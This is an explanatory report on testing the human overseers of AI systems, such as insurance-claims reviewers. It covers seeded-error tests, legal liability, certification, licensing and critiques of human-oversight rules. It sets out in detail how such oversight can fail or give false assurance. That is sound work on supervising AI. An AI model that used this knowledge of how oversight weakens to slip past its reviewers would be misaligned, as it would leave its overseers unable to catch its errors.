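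If the overseer had passed her test, the insurer has good evidence that it chose her with care. In a parallel case, *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed negligent-hiring claims against freight brokers, the companies that choose a haulier for each load. Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence pointed to reasonable vetting as a way for brokers to limit their liability, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026).

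The protection a pass gives depends on the test. About 44 of the insurer's 60 overseers pass, and two or three of those are weak, so a pass lowers the chance that a given overseer is weak from 17% to about 5%. That is useful, unless the AI has changed since the overseer took the test. A very good score can also help the customer, whose lawyer can argue that an overseer who normally spots this kind of error wasn't paying attention.

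If the overseer had failed a test and stayed in the job, the customer's case is much stronger. The haulier in *Montgomery* had a "conditional" safety rating from federal regulators, who had found problems including driver qualifications and crash rates. Illinois Lawyer Now's *U.S. Supreme Court Unanimously Rules in Favor of Negligent Hiring Freight Broker* (2026) reports the injured man's argument that this rating had put the broker on notice. The Supreme Court decided only that he could sue, not that the broker had been negligent. A customer could similarly argue that a failed test had put the overseer's employer on notice.

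Still, about half of the people who fail the insurer's test are competent, so keeping one of them at work isn't automatically unreasonable. Much depends on what the insurer did after she failed. Having a colleague check her files while she waited for a longer test would be a sensible response. The insurer would have very little defense if a manager filed the score and kept sending her urgent heart cases.

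The customer must also show that a competent overseer would more likely than not have caught the error. Suppose the overseer who missed it catches 70% of errors and a competent one catches 85%. If all errors are equally hard to catch, a competent overseer would have had an 85% chance of catching this one. But if some errors are harder than others, and competent overseers catch everything that weak ones do plus half of what weak ones miss, the chance is only 50%, which isn't enough. The type of error could therefore decide the case, and the insurer's own results might show how many competent overseers catch errors like it.

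### Keeping a bad score from the jury

American courts generally don't let a claimant use someone's past carelessness to prove that they were careless on a particular occasion. A failed test is therefore mainly evidence against the employer, and the employer can sometimes keep it out of the trial.

The leading Californian case is *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), decided by the state's Supreme Court. A lorry driver had been in two earlier accidents, and had left without good reason or been fired from three of his last four driving jobs. The jury heard about this record and gave his employer 35% of the blame for hiring and keeping him, more than the 20% it gave him for his driving. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the jury shouldn't have heard about his record. The employer had offered to accept liability for any negligence by the driver, so its own negligence in choosing him could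 add nothing to what it owed. The court was following its own 1954 decision, which it said reflected the majority view among American jurisdictions. In the 1954 case, the jury never learned of a driver's 37 traffic violations, one of them a manslaughter conviction.

The insurer could try to do the same by accepting liability for any carelessness by the overseer and then asking the judge to exclude her score. It is unclear how far the rule extends beyond driving. In *Tentative Ruling*, Ellis (2025), a California trial judge, asked the lawyers in a case about an attack by a third party whether any court had applied *Diaz* to similar facts. In *Dodging Diaz*, Rudorfer and Vespermann (2025), who represent claimants, complain that employers use the case to exclude even extreme evidence of their own negligence, but describe how they preserved a negligent-supervision claim.

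*Diaz* also doesn't rule out claims that don't depend on the choice of employee. The court's example was an employer that provides a defective vehicle. For an overseer, the equivalent might be a screen that hides the medical report, or a queue too long for anyone to read properly.

Test results could also support a claim for punitive damages. In California, an employer can have to pay punitive damages for an employee's conduct if, for example, a senior manager knew in advance that the employee was unfit and kept them on in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A state appeals court held in 2017 that an employer can still face such a claim after accepting vicarious liability. Keeping an overseer on after one failed 20-error test probably wouldn't prove conscious disregard, but doing so after three failures in a row might.

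### Is it safer not to test?

A cautious lawyer might advise the insurer not to test its overseers. If each overseer reviews 90 wrong refusals a year, the 50 competent overseers miss a total of 675 and the ten weak ones miss 270. Even if the test identified all ten weak overseers and the insurer replaced them with competent people, its overseers would still miss 810 errors a year. Any customer who sued over one of those errors could ask for the test records.

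The advice makes most sense in the United States, where each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's relevant documents before trial. Claimants in Germany have no comparable general right.

But the records do the most harm when someone fails a test and keeps working as before. An insurer that acts on its results will mostly create records that help it. American courts have also doubted that companies need secrecy before they will examine their own safety. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from disclosure, reasoning that companies have plenty of other reasons to carry them out, including avoiding lawsuits. And under the federal rules of evidence, if the insurer starts testing after the heart case, the customer can't use that decision to prove that the insurer was negligent before.

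Not knowing of a problem is an even weaker defence where the law requires competence. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires the overseers of high-risk systems to actually be competent, so a deployer that never checked their competence can't plead ignorance. The duty probably won't cover the insurer's claims system, but it will cover a bank's credit scoring from 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms.

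Deployers that breach Article 26 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter XII Penalties*. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a lender with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000. Lawmakers extended this lower cap in July to slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, according to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act.

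When setting a fine, authorities consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A deployer can cite testing and retraining its overseers as evidence of such measures, but ignoring a string of failed tests makes a negligent breach look intentional. Hiding the scores is also risky, because giving an authority incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

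The fines don't compensate anyone who was hurt. The EU proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but dropped it, so injured people mostly depend on national law.

### Safety records that outsiders can't use

Medicine and aviation have tried to solve this problem by protecting some safety records. Nearly every US state has a peer-review law, which keeps a hospital committee's assessment of a doctor's work out of malpractice cases. The idea is that doctors will criticise a colleague more honestly if patients' lawyers can't read what they said. But federal courts often decline to apply this protection in cases under federal law. In *Virmani v. Novant Health* (2001), an appeals court let a doctor who alleged race discrimination see the reviews of his colleagues, which he needed to show that the hospital had treated him differently.

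The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information that healthcare providers collect to report to a patient safety organisation, a body that studies errors across many hospitals. It doesn't cover patients' medical records or documents that a hospital keeps for another purpose. A hospital might be able to use the Act to protect the results of a voluntary seeded-error test. If a regulator required the test, the results would probably lose this protection, because the hospital would be keeping them to meet a legal duty. The insurer can't use the Act because it doesn't provide healthcare.

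Aviation, the field that critics of blame most often hold up as a model, protects people who report their own mistakes. Pilots can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes the names before sharing it. If a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. But the waiver doesn't apply to accidents, crimes or cases that reveal a lack of competence, and failed proficiency checks still go into the national database of pilots' records. Leniency from the regulator also doesn't necessarily keep a report out of court. After a Comair plane crashed in Kentucky in 2006, a federal judge refused to recognise a privilege for reports that pilots had made under a different voluntary programme.

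In 2015 a trainee paediatrician in Britain, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, was convicted of manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy. Afterwards, many British doctors feared that prosecutors could use the honest reflections they write for their appraisals, although hers weren't part of the evidence at her trial. A government review in 2018 recommended that the General Medical Council lose its power to demand such notes.

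The main objection to protecting safety records is that it hides evidence from people who were hurt. If the overseer in the heart case had failed four tests and the law kept the results secret, the customer might never learn that the insurer had known. Florida's voters accepted this objection in 2004, when about 81% of them approved a constitutional amendment that gives patients access to records of medical errors. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the federal patient safety law didn't override the amendment.

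It is also unclear how much this protection improves safety. Hospitals in every state review their doctors, so it is hard to tell what they would do without the protection. The argument for secrecy is stronger for practice exercises, which depend on people being willing to show their weaknesses, than for a test they have to take to be allowed to do the job.

### What the overseer risks

The best-known prosecution of an AI overseer followed the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she walked a bicycle across a street at night. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated"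 felony, which the court could later reduce to a misdemeanour, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber.

Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber, they found, had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The company had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Investigators listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

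Vasquez might well have passed a proficiency test, since braking for a pedestrian isn't difficult. The hard part was watching the road for hours while the car drove competently, which a short test measures badly. Uber decided how long people had to watch and whether anyone sat beside them.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that cases like this follow a pattern. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry. Her other examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of an Air France plane that crashed in 2009, according to Observer columnist John Naughton's blog, Memex.

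The argument explains why the outcome looks lopsided, with one conviction for the person in the seat and none for the company that designed the job. It doesn't show that Vasquez was blameless, since she had a brake pedal and one main duty. Testing could make this imbalance worse, because an employer can use a certificate to argue that it supplied a qualified person who then failed. But test records can also protect an overseer. If the whole team catches far fewer errors at the end of a shift, she can use the records to show that the workload was the problem.

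Criminal charges are rare, and an overseer is more likely to have to pay damages. Injured people usually sue the employer, which has more money, but English law has long allowed an employer to recover its loss from a careless employee. British insurers have mostly agreed not to use this right. California generally makes employers cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs.

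German law has more detailed rules protecting employees. An employee who harms the employer through slight negligence pays nothing, and after ordinary negligence the two usually share the loss. Gross negligence normally means paying in full. Courts may limit the amount if it is far out of proportion to the employee's wages, but in 1997 the Federal Labour Court held a doctor fully liable for exceptionally gross negligence after a patient received blood of the wrong group. If an outsider sues the employee directly, she can require her employer to cover its share, though this doesn't help much if the employer is bankrupt. The employer's fault also counts, so an overseer who failed a test but was kept on urgent cases by the insurer would have a strong argument for paying less.

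### The AI maker's share

When an overseer misses a software error, the software's maker may be liable, and in the EU that liability is about to grow. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

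The most important rule for overseers is in Article 13, which keeps the maker fully liable to the victim when a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause the harm. The maker can't reduce the compensation by arguing that a trained person should have caught the error. National law may still let the maker recover part of the money from the overseer's employer, whose test records could become evidence in that dispute.

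The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a high-risk system that gives overseers no practical way to notice or override its errors might trigger this presumption. The maker also stays responsible for defects that its updates introduce.

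The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. A customer whose only loss from a wrong refusal was money appears to have no claim under it. The heart patient was injured, but a court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect safety from a claims program as they are from an insulin pump.

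An insurer that builds its own AI counts as a manufacturer under the directive, because the definition includes companies that develop products for their own use. The insurer could therefore face a product claim as well as a negligence claim, and might have to disclose its overseers' test results if they bear on whether the system was safe.

In Britain, strict product liability probably doesn't cover software that isn't part of a physical product, though the Law Commission plans to review this. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, according to the taskforce's statement, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. That gives developers a reason to insist on a human reviewer even if the reviewer achieves little. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says that, unless a contract shifts the risk,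 negligence claims are more likely to fall on deployers and the developers of specific applications than on the makers of general-purpose models.

### Bodies that certify overseers

If an outside body had certified the overseer, the heart patient might also want to sue that body. She has no contract with it, so she would have to persuade a court that it owed her a duty of care.

English courts have been more willing to find such a duty when someone is physically hurt. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor for a ship-classification society let a damaged ship continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords rejected the cargo owners' claim against the society. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed.

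The EU leaves much of the question of liability to national law. After a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, patients sued TÜV Rheinland, the German body that had approved the company's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that EU law was meant to protect patients but did not itself make the certifier liable to them. A Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

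A government examiner may be much harder to sue. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims over the FAA's certification of a Boeing 707 that later caught fire in flight, because federal law doesn't allow lawsuits over policy choices such as how thoroughly an agency checks manufacturers' work.

Even if the certifier owed the patient a duty, she couldn't prove negligence just by showing that it had certified a weak overseer, because about 24% of weak overseers pass a 20-error test by luck. She would do better to argue that the certifier should have known its test was too short, or that it had reused errors that candidates were sharing with each other. Neither argument helps when the employer certifies its own staff, as California lets robotaxi companies do with remote drivers, because there is no separate certifier to sue.

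## What would a workable regime for overseer competence look like?

The insurer's original policy, a single test with 20 planted errors, would remove more competent people than weak ones and would be hard to defend in most of the disputes described so far. A better regime depends first on whether the employer, an independent certification body or the state does the testing. An employer could also test its oversight arrangement as a whole without scoring individuals.

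### Tests run by the employer

An employer knows its own AI system, so it can build the most realistic test. British financial firms already vouch for some of the people who oversee algorithms. Since 2016 they have had to certify that certain staff below senior management are "fit and proper" for jobs in which they could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Firms must repeat the assessment at least once a year, according to *The Certification Regime*, a guide from their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

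The FCA's certification rules cover people who approve the use of a trading algorithm or decide whether it still complies with the firm's obligations, even if the firm bought the algorithm. At a British insurer, the head of a large claims-processing unit might also need a certificate, but the 60 people who review individual claims generally wouldn't.

In April 2026 the UK government said it would remove this regime from legislation. According to its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, firms had complained about thousands of individual assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority warned that standards might become inconsistent, particularly at smaller firms. The law firm HSF Kramer says the change needs a new bill, after which the regulators could write a more flexible version into their own rules.

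Many of the complaints came from firms that pay for the assessments, but the complaints are plausible because a manager can declare someone fit and proper without watching them work. A seeded-error test is less likely to become a formality because people can fail it, though an employer could plant only easy errors. The employer also has a financial interest in which errors its overseers catch, and it can't remove that conflict of interest by itself.

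### Certification by an independent body

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. It governs how they operate and leaves the content of each exam to a separate "certification scheme". Somebody would still have to decide what a person overseeing AI used on insurance claims or head scans must be able to do.

The latest edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results" and distinguishes it from qualification, which means education, training or work experience. Exams under the standard may be written, oral, practical or observational, so an exam for AI overseers could include planted errors. The standard also sets rules on impartiality, recertification, appeals and, for the first time, the certification body's use of AI.

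Accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow the standard. One of them, the International Accreditation Service (IAS), distinguishes certification from a training certificate in *Personnel Certification Bodies*. A training certificate shows that someone completed a course, and it may last for life. Certification comes from an independent body, expires unless renewed, and can be withdrawn. Accredited certifiers have until 27 March 2029 to move to the new edition of the standard (IAS, 2026).

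The closest thing to a certification movement for overseers is in a different job, AI assurance, which involves auditing and evaluating AI systems. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or know this field for *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Nearly all thought certification would help, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisations. One said that some certifications "just look nice" while others imply real capability, and that it is hard to tell which is which.

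Groves and colleagues also warn that someone with a general certificate might wrongly approve a system in a field they don't understand. They recommend modular tracks so people can show expertise in a particular area. An overseer's certificate would need to be mostly specialist, since different oversight jobs have little in common.

Britain is moving slowly towards an AI assurance profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge and that none came from a body accredited by the national accreditation service. The government considered certifying people, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with people but thought it was too early for a regulated profession. A consortium is now working on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to BCS's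 *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

A more detailed certification tends to go out of date sooner, as RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, points out. A general certificate in AI oversight might stay valid for years but show little about whether someone can catch a particular system's errors. A certificate for one version of the insurer's claims system would show more, but the supplier might replace that version within three months.

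An independent testing body doesn't profit when overseers miss errors, which is its main advantage over an employer. But it earns fees from candidates, so it has some reason not to fail too many of them. Accreditation reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### A state licence

A licensing requirement would make it illegal to work as an overseer without passing an exam, and overseers would have to pass further checks to keep their licences. This would give the public the strongest guarantee of competence, but economists have found that occupational licensing can be expensive.

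Blair and Chung (2019) compared areas on either side of US state borders where licensing rules differed, and estimated that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average. A 2015 White House review reported that studies had found that licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%, mostly without clear improvements in quality. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) estimated that licensing eliminates about 12% of the value that an occupation creates for workers and consumers, after accounting for higher pay and any gain in quality.

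Licensing overseers could also backfire in a way that licensing plumbers can't. If licensed overseers are scarce and expensive, a company may give each of them more cases to review, or automate the decision completely where the law allows it. The overseers would then be better qualified but have less time for each case, or no person would review the case at all.

Licensing can still save lives when mistakes are deadly. A study of American midwives between 1900 and 1940 found that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Remote driving of heavy trucks is similar in that a mistake can kill a stranger who had no chance to check the driver's skill. Most claims review doesn't carry this risk. A state that does license overseers could limit the cost by letting anyone take the exam, with or without a degree, and by accepting other states' licences.

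### Testing the whole arrangement

An employer can plant errors in the work a team reviews and record only how many the team as a whole catches. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in companies, similarly treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state as an assumption, rather than taking for granted that review improves the result.

A team test can reveal problems that have nothing to do with anyone's ability. According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight depends on the overseer's capability, but also on whether errors are detectable and whether the available interventions work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't exercise independent judgement in practice. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise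 they need, and whether their job gives them the necessary time, evidence, authority and organisational protection.

This kind of test also takes little time. Five planted errors per overseer are enough for a fairly precise team score. Reviewing the resulting 300 files takes 60 hours in total, compared with 1,200 hours if each overseer had 100 planted errors.

Improving the oversight arrangement may help customers more than replacing people. The insurer's AI wrongly refuses 5,400 claims a year. If all ten weak overseers became as good as their colleagues, the team would catch 135 more of these errors than it does now. If a better screen raised every overseer's hit rate by five percentage points, the team would catch 270 more than it does now. To confirm that effect, the insurer would need roughly 1,600 planted errors, or about 27 per overseer, with half shown on the old screen.

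The main drawback is that the team's respectable average hit rate of 82.5% hides its ten weak members.

| Design | Accuracy | Cost | Legal exposure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's own test | Best match to the actual system, if each person sees enough errors | High for the employer | Highest, because the employer collects the scores and acts on them | Low without an outside appeal |
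| Independent certification | Good for skills that different systems share, weaker for one system's errors | Exam fees and study time | Moderate, because the employer must still justify requiring it | Fairly high if an accreditor checks the certifier |
| State licence | Consistent across employers but slow to follow updates | Highest for society | Lower for employers that comply, though workers may challenge the state | High from the employer, though licence holders may lobby for tougher entry rules |
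| Test of the whole arrangement | Good for the team, uninformative about individuals | Lowest | Lowest, because nobody receives a score | Depends on who runs it |

### How to test individuals fairly

The insurer should begin with a team test. It should add individual scores only for people whose approval is the last check before serious harm, since a hidden weak overseer matters most there. Respondents to the British consultation also wanted certification to focus on high-risk roles and complained that it covered junior staff. In this example, all 60 overseers occasionally receive urgent medical claims, so they all take the test.

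They should review realistic claims files, because US law could treat a general test of memory or attention as a medical examination.

Overseers should help set the pass mark, because they know which errors a careful person can reasonably miss. One established way to do this is the Angoff method. Judges estimate how likely a barely competent person would be to catch each error, and the average of their estimates becomes the pass mark. Suppose a panel of managers, overseers and outside adjusters thinks such a person would catch 95% of 30 easy errors, 80% of 50 moderate ones and 60% of 20 hard ones:

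30 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.60 = 80.5

The insurer could then defend a pass mark of 80 out of 100, which it couldn't do when it simply chose 80%. The panel's estimates may still be too optimistic, so it should compare them with the results of a trial round that doesn't count.

Nobody should lose the role over a single series. An overseer who catches fewer than 80 errors should get retraining and then be tested on another 100. A competent overseer has about a 0.5% chance of failing both series. With 50 competent overseers, the insurer would wrongly remove about one person every four years. If retraining doesn't help, a weak overseer has about a 96% chance of failing both.

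This takes more than a year, which is too long to leave a very weak overseer unsupervised. If an overseer catches 12 or fewer of any set of 25 planted errors, the insurer should therefore have a colleague start checking her files. Someone who catches only 40% of errors on average would trigger this check about 85% of the time, and a competent overseer almost never would. The check protects customers and isn't disciplinary.

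Practice results should stay separate from the scores that count, so that people don't hide which kinds of error they find difficult to spot. Trainers can run practice sessions without recording names, so there are no individual results to leak or hand over in a lawsuit. The scored errors go into a different file, and everyone knows the consequences of those errors before the year begins.

An overseer who fails both series should be able to appeal to an experienced adjuster from outside the company. The adjuster would see the disputed files and could discard an error if the correct answer is debatable, or order a new series. The adjuster should be an outsider because the insurer saves money when overseers miss wrongful refusals. ISO/IEC 17024 has a section on appeals for certification bodies, and an employer's own test needs an appeals process at least as much.

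A material change to the AI should also trigger a retest. The FCA's *SYSC 27.2 Requirements of the certification regime* applies a similar rule to people. If someone moves to a job that requires different competence, the firm should assess them before they start rather than at the yearly check. The insurer could treat a new underlying model, or a new type of claim, as material. It would then give each overseer five errors from the new version. If the team's hit rate falls by five percentage points or more, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the insurer should retrain everyone before it scores anyone on the new errors.

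The insurer can find these new errors without a separate review, because its overseers already check every decision. In the first two weeks after an update, they review about 24,000 claims. If the AI is wrong in 1% of them, the overseers should catch nearly 200 errors, which the insurer can plant in other overseers' queues. It should also include a few errors from customers' successful appeals, because a set made up only of errors that overseers caught would be too easy.

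### The insurer's year

The estimate below assumes an eight-hour day and 12 minutes per file, which gives the 40 claims a day used earlier. Preparing and checking each planted error takes an hour and a half. The 400 planted files include 100 new ones for each of two material updates. In the first year, 13 people fall short of 80, as calculated earlier.

| When | What happens | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
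| January | A panel of six, including three elected overseers, spends three days setting the standard. Overseers can ask for disability adjustments. | 144 |
| January to November | Experienced adjusters prepare 400 planted files and replace those that become outdated. | 600 |
| February to November | Each overseer reviews 100 planted errors during normal work and learns immediately whether she caught each one. | 1,200 |
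| Every quarter | Overseers attend an hour of unrecorded practice in groups of ten. | 264 |
| All year | An adjuster re-examines 20 of each overseer's overrides to look for false alarms. | 240 |
| All year | An analyst keeps the records and checks for differences between groups. | 400 |
| January to March of the next year | Those who fell short get three days of retraining and a second series. A colleague re-reads a tenth of their files. | 1,181 |
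| April | The insurer decides who keeps the role, and the outside adjuster hears about four appeals. | 40 |

The total is about 4,070 hours, which is 3.8% of the overseers' working time, or slightly more than two full-time jobs. If retraining or replacing the ten weak overseers works, fewer people will fall short the following year, and the total will drop to about 3,270 hours.

Twenty overrides are too few to support an individual pass mark on false alarms. If many of an overseer's overrides were wrong, a trainer should discuss them with her. An overseer who flags a third of her files to catch every planted error will be obvious from the number of flags.

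At $50 an hour, the first year costs about $203,000. The regime would identify nearly all of the weak overseers, who would catch about 130 more wrongful refusals a year once brought up to standard. At an average of $2,000 per claim, those catches are worth $260,000 to customers. The margin is small, and it excludes the cost of recruiting replacements. For travel claims, the insurer could reasonably stop after the team test. Individual testing is easier to justify for urgent medical claims, where a missed error can harm someone's health as well as their finances.

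### Do tests give bad systems cover?

Green, a prominent critic of human oversight rules, would probably find this regime too trusting. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they rely on people for oversight that research suggests people can't reliably provide. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and people who override an algorithm often make its decisions worse. The rules therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms and to blame junior staff when something goes wrong.

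Green gives the example of the Detroit police, who wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A better-trained detective might have prevented the arrest, but the detective's superiors chose to use such a system.

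Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it. Each agency's report would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it. Researchers would first study how ordinary people use the system in a laboratory, then how practitioners use it. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the report, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight afterwards.

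Seeded-error tests can supply some of the evidence Green asks for, as long as a bad result can count against the AI. The insurer should set a minimum team hit rate in advance, for example 75%, and stop using AI for those claims if the team stays below it after a new screen and retraining. Otherwise, the insurer could respond to every bad result by replacing a few overseers, which is the blame-shifting Green describes.

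Better testing cannot answer another part of the argument, which is that even perfect oversight can make an unjust system look acceptable. If the insurer's policy excludes treatment that people badly need, an overseer who correctly applies the exclusion passes the test. Somebody has to decide whether to use AI for such refusals before anyone tests the people who check them.

### When the AI is better than its overseer

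The World Economic Forum article on the "oversight paradox" compares people and AI on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. If an AI knows more than the person checking it, testing that person's proficiency might seem pointless.

A less knowledgeable overseer can still be useful, because some errors are easy to recognise. An adjuster who couldn't match the AI's knowledge of heart disease can notice that it read the wrong patient's file. But the overseer must rarely overturn correct decisions. If every override takes effect, oversight reduces the total number of errors only when

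AI error rate × hit rate > (1 − AI error rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the AI gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong and the overseers catch 82.5% of those errors, correcting about 83 decisions. If they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they add 99 errors, and the insurer ends up with more errors than if nobody had checked. Checking reduces the total only if they overturn fewer than about one correct decision in 120. If the AI were wrong only once in 1,000 claims, the limit would be about one in 1,200.

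The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Wrongly refusing a heart operation does more harm than wrongly paying for a suitcase, so oversight of urgent refusals can be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors. A second reader could confirm overrides before they take effect. This would remove many false alarms, but it would discourage overrides if it slowed them down.

The article recommends that overseers regularly practise without the AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. An hour a month for each of the insurer's overseers would add 720 hours a year. This practice might preserve their skill at judging claims, but it wouldn't help them recognise mistakes they never had the skill to spot.

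The objection is right about those mistakes. Examiners can only plant errors they recognise, so an overseer might catch every planted error and still miss subtler ones. The company then needs other safeguards, such as limits on what the AI may do without further checks. It could also compare the AI's decisions with what later happened. A person can still listen to the customer and take responsibility for the decision, but the company shouldn't claim that this person reliably catches the AI's errors.

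### Which design suits which job

An employer's own test, with an outside appeal, suits people who review many similar files, such as claims or credit decisions, with answers that experts can check. The employer needs enough overseers and files to make the scores meaningful. At a company with two overseers, even the team's result would nearly identify individuals, and the company might do better to hire an outside expert to re-examine a sample of their work.

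Independent certification makes the most sense where overseers at different organisations do much the same task and their employers have a strong reason to prefer a particular answer. The clinicians who confirm refusals for Medicare's WISeR contractors fit that description, since the contractors earn more when refusals stand. Certification could also work for doctors who read scans with AI, because British breast screening already runs a shared exam for its readers. Those doctors would also need a short test on their own hospital's system.

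Licensing is appropriate for remote drivers of cars and heavy trucks, because their mistakes can kill strangers within seconds and much of the skill carries over from one vehicle to another. The case for licensing remote assistants who only advise the car is less clear. Their errors can be dangerous too, but California's combination of company certification and state rules may be enough for now.

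For programmers who supervise coding agents, it is better to test the programmers and the automatic safeguards together than to score each person. Programmers work on different projects, so their individual scores would be hard to compare, and a company can block dangerous commands automatically instead of relying on everyone to notice them. A hospital's clinical safety officer, who watches for a gradual decline in an AI tool's performance, might face a real failure only once in several years. The hospital could simulate a decline and check whether the warning reaches the officer and whether anyone then stops the tool.

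None of the four designs works well when nobody can tell which answers are right. An official who reviews an AI's prediction that a child is at risk may not learn for years, if ever, whether it was correct. An examiner could insert a wrong date of birth or remove a police report to see whether the official notices, but couldn't say which of two careful predictions the official should have overruled. A proficiency test is also no use for a reviewer who has 20 seconds per case or no power to change the outcome. She would fail for reasons already known, and her employer should give her more time or authority before testing her.
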